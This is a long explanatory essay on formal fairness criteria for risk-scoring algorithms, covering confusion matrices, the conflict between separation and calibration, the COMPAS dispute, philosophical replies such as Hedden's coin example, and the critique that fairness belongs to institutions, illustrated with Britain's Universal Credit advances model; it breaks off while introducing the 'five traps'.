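# Formal Criteria for Fair and Explainable Algorithms, and the Institutions That Use Them

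## Scores, decisions and formal criteria

Courts, welfare offices, hospitals, lenders and employers use statistical models to help decide who gets bail, benefits, treatment, credit or a job. Algorithmic fairness is the study of when such decisions wrong the people they affect. It draws on computer science, statistics, philosophy and law, and much of the work consists of mathematical conditions that a fair model should satisfy. A neighbouring field, explainable AI, develops methods for explaining a model's output and technical tests of whether the explanations are accurate. An engineer with the right data can run either kind of test at a desk, but the results don't settle whether the welfare office that uses the model treats people decently. Researchers disagree about how closely passing the tests is connected to decent treatment.

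### One request for money

Ruth, an invented claimant, loses her job and applies for a benefit. The first payment is weeks away and her rent is due, so she fills in a form to ask for an advance. A model converts her answers into a score. A score is the number a model gives a person, usually an estimated probability of some outcome, which here is fraud. Ruth's score is 0.14. Managers have already set a threshold of 0.10, the score above which the office treats a person differently, so her request goes to a caseworker instead of straight to payment. The caseworker reads the file, asks for a tenancy agreement, and can then pay her, refuse her or pass the case to investigators, who would check bank records and interview her. If the office refuses her request, she can appeal to a tribunal that can overturn the decision.

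The model only converts the answers into a score of 0.14. Software then compares that score with the threshold of 0.10, which people chose. People also wrote the form and chose what the model should predict, and they carry out the review, the investigation and the appeal.

Britain has a real system roughly like this. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Its public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a machine-learning classifier that assesses the risk of requests for advances before payment. A DWP fairness assessment with the same title reports that the department paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, explains that the algorithm gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above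 a threshold for staff to review. Caseworkers review these cases manually and no automated decision follows, according to *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, UKAuthority's trade-press report on the national auditor's findings.

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results by protected characteristic (age, disability, race and the other traits that equality law covers). In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This answer covers only direct referral. A model could still select claims for a caseworker to review, and the caseworker could then refer some of them for investigation. The department gave no figures for either step.

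Ruth's office is an institution, meaning an organised practice with roles, rules, purposes and routes of appeal. Its purposes conflict, since it exists to get money quickly to people who cannot pay the rent and also to keep money from people who have no right to it. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that a model should be compared with a bureaucracy rather than a human mind. Bureaucracies have fixed rules, prescribed roles and rights of challenge because individual officials are inconsistent and their reasoning is hard to see, so the fact that people are black boxes too does not justify a model without those protections. The chapter gives the example of an automated system for deciding who qualified for a state-funded carer, in which an assessor recorded that an amputee had no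 foot problems. A caseworker with some discretion, or an appeal, can catch this kind of error.

### Counting the errors

To build the model, the office needs a target variable, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. This outcome may differ from what the office cares about. Published descriptions vary even for the British model. Counsel reports that it learns from past fraudulent claims, while UKAuthority reports that it learns from claimant histories and fraud referrals. A referral records only a suspicion, so a model trained on referrals could score Ruth quite differently from one trained on claims found to be fraudulent.

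Now suppose that 10,000 people ask Ruth's office for an advance, and that 400 of the requests are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 4%. With the threshold at 0.10 the office flags 1,000 people. Sorting everyone by flag and outcome gives a table that statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 true positives | 760 false positives | 1,000 |
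| Not flagged | 160 false negatives | 8,840 true negatives | 9,000 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

"Positive" means only that the score was above the threshold. The term causes a lot of confusion because a positive is usually good news in hiring but bad news in fraud detection. Ruth is honest, so she is one of the 760.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the office wrongly flags, here 760 out of 9,600, or 7.9%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses, here 160 out of 400, or 40%. The false positive share divides the same 760 by all 10,000 people in the group, which gives 7.6%. The two false positive figures are close only because fraud is rare. In a group where half the people had the outcome, the share would be half the rate. Although the office wrongly flags only 7.9% of honest claimants, 76% of the people its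 caseworkers call are honest, because honest claimants are so numerous.

The choice of threshold depends on how bad the office considers each kind of error. Suppose stopping an honest claimant carries a loss of $a$, missing a fraudulent one carries a loss of $b$, and correct decisions carry none. For a person whose probability of fraud is $p$, flagging has an expected loss of $(1-p)a$ and not flagging has an expected loss of $pb$, so flagging has the lower expected loss whenever $p > a/(a+b)$. Hardt and Recht (2021) prove the general version in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. A threshold of 0.10 fits an office that thinks a missed fraud is nine times as bad as a needless stop. If the managers thought it was only four times as bad, they would raise the threshold to 0.20 without changing the model. The office might then flag 300 people, 120 of them fraudulent. The false positive rate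 would drop to 1.9%, the false negative rate would rise to 70%, and Ruth would get her money on time.

The table is complete only because its numbers are invented. A real office that investigates only the people it flags never finds out how many frauds it missed.

### What makes a criterion formal

If the 10,000 claimants are divided by nationality into two tables, a typical fairness criterion requires some quantity to be equal in both. The criterion is formal because anyone can check it from the model's inputs, outputs and recorded outcomes alone. The textbook's chapter on *Classification* calls such conditions "observational" and notes that if group, flag and outcome are each yes-or-no, eight numbers are enough to determine whether any of these conditions holds. Explanations have formal criteria too. If an explanation attributes Ruth's score to her change of address, an engineer can alter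 the address, run the model again and see whether the score changes.

Most fairness criteria equalise one of three things across groups: the share of people the office flags, the error rates, or how often people with the same score or label turn out to have the outcome. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) still sorts them this way, and repeats the result that the three kinds conflict except in trivial cases. The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Its critics and its maker could each cite a criterion that supported their side.

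The main argument for formal criteria is that people can use them to check and compare systems. An engineer can check whether a model meets a criterion without knowing anyone's motives or inspecting the model's internals, and can often satisfy the criterion by retraining the model or adjusting the thresholds. A manager can use it to compare two suppliers, or this month with last month. A regulator can write it into a rule and tell when someone has broken it. According to Hardt and Recht, the error-rate gap gave ProPublica, the news organisation that investigated COMPAS, something concrete with which to press the company. Nobody can check a caseworker's hunches in this way until someone counts the resulting decisions.

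Counting a model's results by group can reveal disparities, as it did for the fraud detection model at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every characteristic the department had analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. The charity's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reported that a parliamentary committee had concluded the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and that the department had promised to publish analysis of bias.

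The same case shows that referral rates alone cannot explain why a model refers one group more often than another. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* noted that, in the later published assessment, the model was still more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals. Yet IMA (2026), the monitoring authority for EU citizens' rights in Britain, inspected confidential material and was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Both can be true. *Classification* explains that many features, each slightly correlated with group membership, can together stand in for it almost perfectly. Alternatively, recorded fraud may differ between the groups, for good or bad reasons.

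### The first wave, 1966 to 1976

Formal criteria for fairness are older than machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities that took federal money, and people immediately began to ask whether the tests these institutions used were discriminatory. T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, produced the first quantitative definition of test bias. To apply it to the SAT, the American college admissions test, a researcher fits a single line that predicts students' later grades from their scores. If the predicted grades are consistently too high or too low for a group, the test is biased with respect to that group.

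Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, compared the lines used to predict grades from test scores for black and white students at three integrated colleges. She found no significant difference between the groups' lines at the two eastern colleges. At the southwestern college, the test predicted higher grades for black students than they earned, and she concluded that it was slightly biased in their favour.

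That conclusion depends on trusting the grades. Overprediction could mean that the test scored black students too high, or that their teachers' grades underrated them by more than the test did. The lines would look the same in either case. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018), a history of this research, raises the second possibility. The psychologist Robert Thorndike had complained in 1971 that the whole discussion rested on the assumption that the measure tests were checked against was accurate and unbiased. He wanted to judge the use of a test rather than the test itself.

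Richard Darlington set out four criteria in 1971 and showed that the main ones conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ on the outcome. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group. Computer scientists reintroduced this criterion in 2016 as "equality of opportunity". A leading journal devoted an entire issue to the subject in March 1976, after which research mostly stopped. There were too many criteria and no agreed way to choose between them. Cole wrote in 2001 that decades of work had produced no analysis that could settle whether a test was fair.

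In 1981, without public debate, the US Employment Service began ranking each test-taker only against others of the same ethnic group. Congress banned the practice in 1991. Defenders of testing in these years reasonably worried that the alternative, an interview, would let in more subjective bias. Robert Guion, who worked on employment tests, had argued for measurement in 1966, writing that "the fulfillment of ethical responsibility begins with technical competence".

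### What follows from a pass

If a system meets a formal criterion, that might be enough to show that the institution using it treats people fairly and answers to them. Meeting the criterion might instead be necessary but not enough, or it might be evidence whose weight varies from case to case. Which view is right depends on where unfairness or a lack of accountability could arise, and there are at least three possible places.

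An office may choose the wrong criterion. Suppose Ruth's office flags 100 out of every 1,000 citizens and 100 out of every 1,000 foreigners. It has years of data on citizens but little on foreigners, so 40 of the flagged citizens are fraudulent but only 10 of the flagged foreigners are. The office has then met a criterion of equal flagging rates but stopped 60 honest citizens and 90 honest foreigners. Comparing error rates would show this difference, though any errors in the recorded outcomes would distort those rates too.

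The office may also apply a sensible criterion to the wrong part of the process. Its flags could have equal error rates across groups while its caseworkers demand more paperwork from some people than from others. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026), writing about American anti-fraud work, separates flaws in a model from the habits of the examiners who act on it, such as relying too heavily on the risk score or looking for the kinds of fraud they already know. An audit of the model alone would miss both habits. To its credit, the British department's assessment covers the model, the decisions that staff make after a referral, and how long flagged claimants wait for their money.

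Finally, the practice may be wrong even if it meets the criterion. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, distinguish the fairness of automated decisions from the question of what entitles those in control to make them, which they think researchers have neglected. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan would ask that question first. They argue that if people object to facial analysis because governments use it to oppress them, making it equally accurate for every race is not a useful response. In another chapter, *Relative notions of fairness*, they imagine an employer who looks for applicants willing to accept especially low pay. That employer can treat similar applicants with complete consistency. Ruth may think that no office should hold up a person's rent money over a 14% suspicion. The office could respond with arguments about the cost of fraud and the harm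 of delay, but showing that it holds up every group's money at the same rate would not address her objection.

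## Statistical fairness criteria and why they conflict

When base rates differ between groups, an office usually can't satisfy all three kinds of fairness criterion at once, however good its engineers are. Some researchers conclude that every prediction must be unfair to someone. Others think that some of these criteria aren't requirements of fairness.

### Three criteria and the ideas behind them

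Write $A$ for a person's group, $Y=1$ if the person has the outcome, and $F=1$ if the office flags them. Under statistical parity the office flags the same share of each group:

$$P(F=1 \mid A=a) = P(F=1 \mid A=b)$$

Statistical parity requires burdens, and benefits such as jobs, to be distributed among groups in proportion to their size. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks this suits hiring or university admissions, where a law may require proportional selection, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. The usual objection is that it ignores base rates. If 4% of one group's claims and 2% of another's are fraudulent, an investigator who flagged every fraudulent claim and no others would violate statistical parity.

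Separation compares people who have the same outcome. It requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

$$P(F=1 \mid Y=0, A=a) = P(F=1 \mid Y=0, A=b)$$

$$P(F=0 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(F=0 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

Many researchers call this equalized odds. Its appeal is easiest to see from the position of Ruth, who is honest. If the office stops honest foreigners twice as often as honest citizens, honest foreigners bear more of the burden of catching frauds, even though they have behaved no differently.

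Sufficiency compares people who have the same label, and requires the outcome to be equally common among them in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid F=f, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid F=f, A=b) \quad \text{for } f = 0, 1$$

Replacing the flag with the score $S$ gives calibration. A stricter version, calibration within groups, also requires the scores to be accurate, so that in each group 14% of the people with a score of 0.14 have the outcome. The moral idea is that evidence should count the same whoever it is about. If a caseworker learns that flags are right three-quarters of the time for citizens and half the time for foreigners, she has a reason to interpret the same flag differently depending on the claimant's nationality, which the office presumably wanted to avoid.

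### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, Northpointe's software for scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The scores are based on a questionnaire that does not ask about race. Broward County, Florida, used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 were "low risk" and they grouped everything above that as higher risk. Their counts give these figures:

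| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Rearrested, among those labelled low risk | 35% | 29% |

The reporters stressed the difference in error rates. Among defendants whom the police did not rearrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups, at 63% and 59%. Three other critics, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, showed that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both sides' calculations were correct. The reporters had shown that COMPAS violated separation,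 and their opponents had shown that it roughly satisfied sufficiency.

The departures from exact sufficiency are small, and both go the same way. With either label, the police rearrested black defendants somewhat more often than white ones. If anything, then, the labels understated black defendants' chance of rearrest relative to white defendants'. (Rearrest is a poor stand-in for crime if police arrest some people more readily than others, but that is a different complaint from the one about error rates.)

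Raising the threshold, which some critics said was too low, doesn't remove the gap in false positive rates. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, the rates were 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

The gap in false positive rates would matter a good deal if judges sentenced people by label. Chouldechova considers a policy in which everyone labelled high risk gets one sentence and everyone else gets a shorter one. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is then the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. In Broward County that gap was 21 percentage points, so if the high-risk label added a year, black defendants who would not reoffend would get sentences about eleven weeks longer, on average, than white defendants who would not.

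### Why the criteria cannot all hold

Suppose a model predicts an outcome for two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 40% and 20%. In both groups, it correctly flags 80% of the people who have the outcome and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 400 | 200 |
| True positives | 320 | 160 |
| False positives | 120 | 160 |
| Total flagged | 440 | 320 |
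| Share of flags that are right | 73% | 50% |
| Share of unflagged people with the outcome | 14% | 6% |

Separation holds exactly, yet a flag is correct 73% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B, because a smaller proportion of group B should be flagged. Statistical parity fails, since the office flags 44% of group A and 32% of group B. Equality of the false positive share, the criterion Amsterdam chose for a welfare-fraud model, also fails: the office wrongly flags 12% of group A and 16% of group B.

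The conflict is general. Let a group have $N$ people and a base rate of $p$, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flags that are right. The model rightly flags $Np(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ people and wrongly flags $N(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}$ people, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$. Therefore

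$$\frac{(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})} = \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}$$

and, rearranging,

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \times (1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

This equation, from Chouldechova, gives a false positive rate of 0.667 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group B. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of $p$, their false positive rates must differ. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues reached the same conclusion at about the same time in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017).

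Suppose the engineers now want flags to be right 73% of the time in group B too. If the model still catches 80% of the people with the outcome, its false positive rate in group B must drop to 7.5%, compared with 20% in group A, which violates separation. If the engineers keep the false positive rate at 20%, the model would have to catch 213% of the people in group B who have the outcome, which is impossible however it is trained.

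The equation also accounts for much of the gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants in Broward County. Overall, the COMPAS label was right 61% of the time and missed 37% of reoffenders. If those figures had held for both groups, rearrest rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants would still have produced false positive rates of 42% and 26%, respectively.

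Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores, with no threshold involved. Suppose the scores are calibrated within each group. Suppose also that people with the outcome have the same average score $x$ in both groups, and people without it have the same average score $y$. Calibrated scores are right on average, so each group's average score equals its base rate:

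$$px + (1-p)y = p, \quad \text{or} \quad y = p(1-x+y)$$

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, while $p$ differs. That is possible only if both sides are zero, which means $y=0$ and $x=1$. Everyone with the outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, so the model never makes a mistake.

The exceptions are therefore the two that Darlington found in 1971, equal base rates and perfect prediction. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, call these cases trivial. A yes-or-no label that is wrong about everyone also satisfies both separation and sufficiency. A model that never flags anyone wrongly has a PPV of 100% in every group, but if it satisfies separation, it still violates sufficiency unless it also catches everyone it should. This is because the people it misses make up a larger share of the unflagged in the group with the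 higher base rate.

A small difference in base rates forces only a small gap between false positive rates. If group A's base rate were 21% instead of 40%, equally reliable flags would require false positive rates about one percentage point apart. The conflict is serious when base rates differ widely, and Ben Green responds to the theorem by proposing to change the conditions that produce those differences instead of choosing between criteria. But the theorem poses a dilemma for fairness only if fairness requires all of the criteria.

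### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that fairness requires almost none of the statistical criteria proposed for it. He collects eleven criteria from the literature, most of them versions of the three above, and tests them on a case where he thinks nobody has grounds for complaint.

Each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. A predictor uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the label is above 0.5. In room A, twelve people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten people have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in the expected proportions, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

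| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The argument has three premises:

1. If fairness requires a criterion, a perfectly fair predictor cannot violate it.
2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms. It ignores the rooms and uses the one relevant fact about each person, and no other method could be expected to do better.
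3. The coin predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria. It satisfies only calibration within groups.

Fairness therefore does not require any of the ten criteria. They include the error-rate criteria that the reporters used against COMPAS and the equal reliability of its label, which Northpointe used to defend it.

The gaps arise because room A has mostly easy cases and room B has mostly hard ones. A coin labelled 0.125 will probably land as predicted, while one labelled 0.4 often won't. Hedden's conclusion is about whether predictions are unfair to people because of their group, and he allows that a fair prediction could be used unfairly. He also grants that rooms are nothing like races, since there is no history of oppression by room and a coin's room doesn't affect how it lands. But he needs only one fair case that violates a criterion to show that the criterion isn't necessary for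 fairness.

The first premise is hard to deny and the third is arithmetic, so the replies concentrate on the second premise and on how far the example generalizes. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept that the coin predictor is fair but deny that anything follows about COMPAS. Someone can find a coin's chance of heads by tossing it many times, but a court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant to measure his risk, so it relies on the records of people who resemble him. They argue that people have a right to be treated as individuals, although other considerations can outweigh it, and that predictions from other people's records are open to objection on this ground. To be fair, such predictions may therefore have to meet extra conditions, possibly including separation.

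This limits what the coin case proves. A sceptic might still ask why equal error rates between groups would make up for judging a man by other people's records, since the court would go on judging every defendant that way. Hedden's second version of the case uses real people and ordinary data. It takes any calibrated predictor, such as one for loan default, and assigns the borrowers to two rooms at random. The predictor can still violate the other ten criteria, even though nobody has suffered because of their room. Here Hedden has to assume that each score matches the borrower's actual probability of default. Nielsen and Stewart doubt that anyone ever knows such a probability for a defendant, or even that it makes sense to speak of one. They lean towards thinking that Hedden's cases differ in kind from the ones that separation is meant for.

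The size of the groups also matters. When people are randomly assigned to rooms of twenty, chance can easily put most of the hard cases in one room. In rooms of 20,000 this would almost never happen, and anyone who found a large gap would suspect that the assignment was not random. Gaps between real groups likewise have causes. Hedden has shown that a gap can be innocent, but most of the gaps that auditors find may not be.

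Other philosophers have tried to repair the criteria. In 2023, Fabian Beigang proposed a revised version of equalized odds that matches people across groups who are alike in the relevant respects before comparing error rates. A gap in error rates then cannot arise merely because one group has more hard cases. In Hedden's example, nobody in room A has the same coin as anybody in room B, so there are no matches to compare and the revised criterion is not violated. But someone has to decide which respects are relevant. If the police arrest one group more readily than another, matching defendants by number of arrests would hide that difference.

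Nielsen and Stewart keep separation and weaken calibration. They require only that a group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group, and they prove that this is compatible with separation even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. They admit that the condition is weak. Any yes-or-no label meets it if some people in each group get a yes and some get a no. Groups A and B above already pass both tests, yet a flag is right 73% of the time in one and 50% in the other, so the weaker condition does not address concerns about that difference.

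### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

Hedden's example rules out every criterion except calibration, and there is a good argument for calibration. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines that a COMPAS score of 8 goes with an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for black defendants. A judge who doesn't know this detains everyone with an 8. At that score, a black defendant has a 40% chance of not being rearrested if released, compared with 20% for a white defendant. In effect, the judge has set a lower risk threshold for black defendants without realising it. Defenders of calibration often say it prevents this by making scores "mean the same thing" for everyone.

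Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that each person belongs to many groups. Her example divides people with a score of 8 by race, age and sex into eight equal groups. The outcome occurs in 80% of the black people, the white people, the 20-year-olds and the 35-year-olds, but in 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. Emily is a white woman aged 20, and 70% of the white women aged 20 have the outcome. Her score of 8 might therefore mean 80%, 67.5% or 70%, depending on which group one puts her in. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race would settle what a person's score means only if race were the right way to classify that person.

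COMPAS had this problem. It was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who knew only that the scores were calibrated by race could have badly misread a woman's score. Engineers can calibrate scores within more and more subgroups, which probably makes them more accurate, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group that anyone could define. Hu leaves open the possibility that calibration has some other justification, and people can still use it to look for faults.

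Calibration can also be satisfied in objectionable ways. If an office gives everyone in group A a score of 0.4 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2, matching each group's base rate, the scores are perfectly calibrated within both groups. But with a threshold of 0.3, the office flags everyone in group A and nobody in group B. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not enough for fairness, and suggests that a fair predictor may also have to ignore group membership. These two requirements can conflict, however. If the coins had no labels, and people knew only that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in room B 30% of the time, a predictor would have to use the room to be calibrated. In that case he is inclined to keep calibration and let the predictor use the room, though this is much harder to accept when the groups are races.

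### One threshold or equal error rates

An institution has to act on its scores, and the dispute here is about thresholds. Suppose a score accurately sorts people into two risk levels, 60% and 10%. Group A has 600 people at the higher level and 400 at the lower, and group B has 200 and 800, so the base rates are again 40% and 20%. If the office flags everyone at the higher level, 60% of its flags are right in both groups. But among people who don't have the outcome, it wrongly flags 240 of 600 (40%) in group A and 80 of 800 (10%) in group B.

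To equalise these rates, the office could leave unflagged 450 people in group A whose risk is 60%, while still flagging everyone in group B with the same risk. Or it could flag about 270 people in group B whose risk is only 10%. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel object to both. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) summarises their view that an institution should make its scores as accurate as it can and then apply one threshold to everybody. If releasing a future reoffender does the same harm whoever he is, a single threshold treats equally risky people alike, whereas separate thresholds treat a mistake about one group as less serious than the same mistake about another. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow separate thresholds if the harms differ, for instance if detention does more damage to black defendants than to white ones. Their argument also depends on the risk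 estimates being accurate, which is a strong assumption when they are based on arrest records.

Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In Long's example, a teacher grades two sections of a class. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. She gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 20% of the Bs in each section are mistakes. So 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in section 1 get a B (10%), compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40%). Filbert, who wrote one of those 4 papers, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because of his section. Long answers that a B from this teacher is equally likely to be wrong in either section, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other one. He therefore has no complaint about his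 section, and if nobody has such a complaint, the gap is not unfair.

This argument works as long as the teacher ignores which section a student is in, because Filbert's paper would then get a B in either one. But if she marks every paper the same way and the rates still differ, the A papers in section 2 must look more like B papers than those in section 1 do. That may be chance in a classroom, but in a welfare office, honest people from one group may look more like frauds because they move house more often or work for cash. As Long says, each of them would get the same score in any group, but they might still reasonably object to a practice that so often mistakes people in their circumstances for frauds.

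Long gives another case that is harder to answer. Suppose a court used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid. Equalizing error rates helps a disadvantaged group only when being flagged as high risk is harmful.

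In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends the use of error rates by distinguishing what a decision-maker should believe from what they should do. Sufficiency is relevant to belief, while error rates are relevant to action because they reflect how an institution weighs harming innocent people against missing guilty ones. That balance, she argues, should not depend on a person's group. In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for black defendants, but only about half the false negative rate for white defendants. Mistakes tended to keep black defendants in jail and let white defendants out.

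However, the ratio is not a reliable guide to the balance. In Hedden's example, it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the predictor applies the same threshold to everyone. Hellman treats a difference in the ratio as a possible sign of unfairness rather than as unfairness itself, and thinks it is a reason to look at how the institution weighs its mistakes. Her view is therefore closer to Long's than it first appears. Long concedes that such a difference can indicate a problem, but because nearly every predictor has one, he expects the search for equal rates to distract people from bad thresholds and inaccurate scores.

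Loi and Heitz think that the right criterion depends on who uses the score and who is harmed by its mistakes. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination, which, as they define it, generally leaves one group worse off. In their first case, Ann and Bob use a recommendation system that estimates how likely they are to enjoy a film. The scores are accurate for women but not for men. An enjoyable film is worth +1, a bad one −1, and not watching is worth 0, so both watch whenever the score is above 0.5. This rule always gives Ann the best choice available, but it leads Bob to watch films he is unlikely to enjoy. Men end up worse off because their scores are miscalibrated. Equal error rates would not fix this. If men's mistakes are mostly films they had a 10% chance of enjoying and women's are films they had a 40% chance of enjoying, a man loses 0.8 per mistake on average and a woman loses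 0.2.

Loi and Heitz's other case is a judge who decides on parole. The only harm they count is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. If the judge does this to the same share of men and women who would not reoffend, neither sex is worse off, even if "high risk" is a less reliable label for one of them. Violating sufficiency is therefore not unfair in this case. This result depends on averaging the harm over only those prisoners who would not reoffend. If one averages over all prisoners, as Loi and Heitz acknowledge in a note, equal error rates no longer guarantee equal harm, and the judge would instead have to equalise false positives as a share of all prisoners of each sex. Somebody has to choose which average to use, because the statistics don't determine it.

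### Evidence of unfairness

A fairly common view is that a violated criterion is evidence of unfairness but does not constitute it. Hedden says his argument is compatible with this view. A gap in false positive rates can come from different base rates, or from one group having more hard cases. It can also come from miscalibrated scores, separate thresholds, or a model that uses address as a stand-in for race. An auditor can narrow down the cause by checking calibration at each score, or by calculating how large a gap the base rates alone would produce. In Broward County, base rates alone would produce a gap of 16 percentage points, and the actual gap is 21.

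On this view, equalizing error rates for its own sake is a mistake. An office that adjusts its thresholds until the rates match removes the symptom, whatever its cause, and can no longer use the rates to find that cause.

The view does not specify what a gap in error rates is evidence of. Hedden would look for a model that relies on group membership or on substitutes for it, Long for bad thresholds and inaccurate scores, and Hellman for an institution that cares less about some people's innocence. They could study the same gap and disagree about whether anything was wrong. It is also unclear how large a gap should have to be before an institution must explain it, or who should judge the explanation. A regulator can easily enforce a rule that requires equal false positive rates, but a rule against unexplained gaps is much harder to enforce because the institution usually has the data and can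 always offer an explanation.

Explaining the gap may not be enough. Hedden thinks a fair predictor's effects on a disadvantaged group are sometimes a good reason to change or abandon it, though he would often prefer to change something else, such as the bail rules or the tax system. Long defends calibration but says that it may be fairest to abolish most pretrial detention. A court that traces its gap to base rates has learned that a better model won't remove it, but the court still has to decide whether to keep jailing people based on their scores.

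## Is fairness a property of a model or of the institution that uses it?

The criteria in the COMPAS dispute apply to scores and labels. But a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or to jail, often after a bail hearing of two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025). If the judge ignores the score, its fairness matters little to the defendant. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that it is a mistake to call a model fair without considering its setting.

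### The abstraction error

Programmers routinely describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, a habit they call abstraction. Selbst and colleagues, who work on fair machine learning themselves, think the habit fails when the thing one wants to describe is fairness. Their argument has three premises:

1. Fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice or employment.
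2. A model is only one component of such a system. Judges, police officers, rules and lawyers are others.
3. A property of the whole system does not meaningfully apply to one component considered apart from the rest.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" argues that calling a model fair without reference to a setting is a category error, or an "abstraction error".

The third premise is too strong. An engineer who discovers that a model adds two points to every black defendant's score can reasonably call it unfair without knowing how the court uses it. But finding no such defect doesn't show that the court will use the model fairly, just as sound brakes don't make a car safe if the driver is drunk. The argument is therefore much stronger against claims that a model is fair than against claims that one is unfair, and Selbst and colleagues are mostly concerned with claims of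 fairness.

Engineers still tend to treat fairness as a property of software. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) examined 45 literature reviews from software engineering. All 45 defined fairness by how a system distributes its results, and 19 called it a formal property of the system. Nineteen also said that fairness depends on how the decision is made.

### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues describe five ways of making the error. The *framing trap* is modelling only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. For example, a vendor might promise that racial disparities in treatment will stay below some percentage if a court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, without modelling the judge who decides the treatment.

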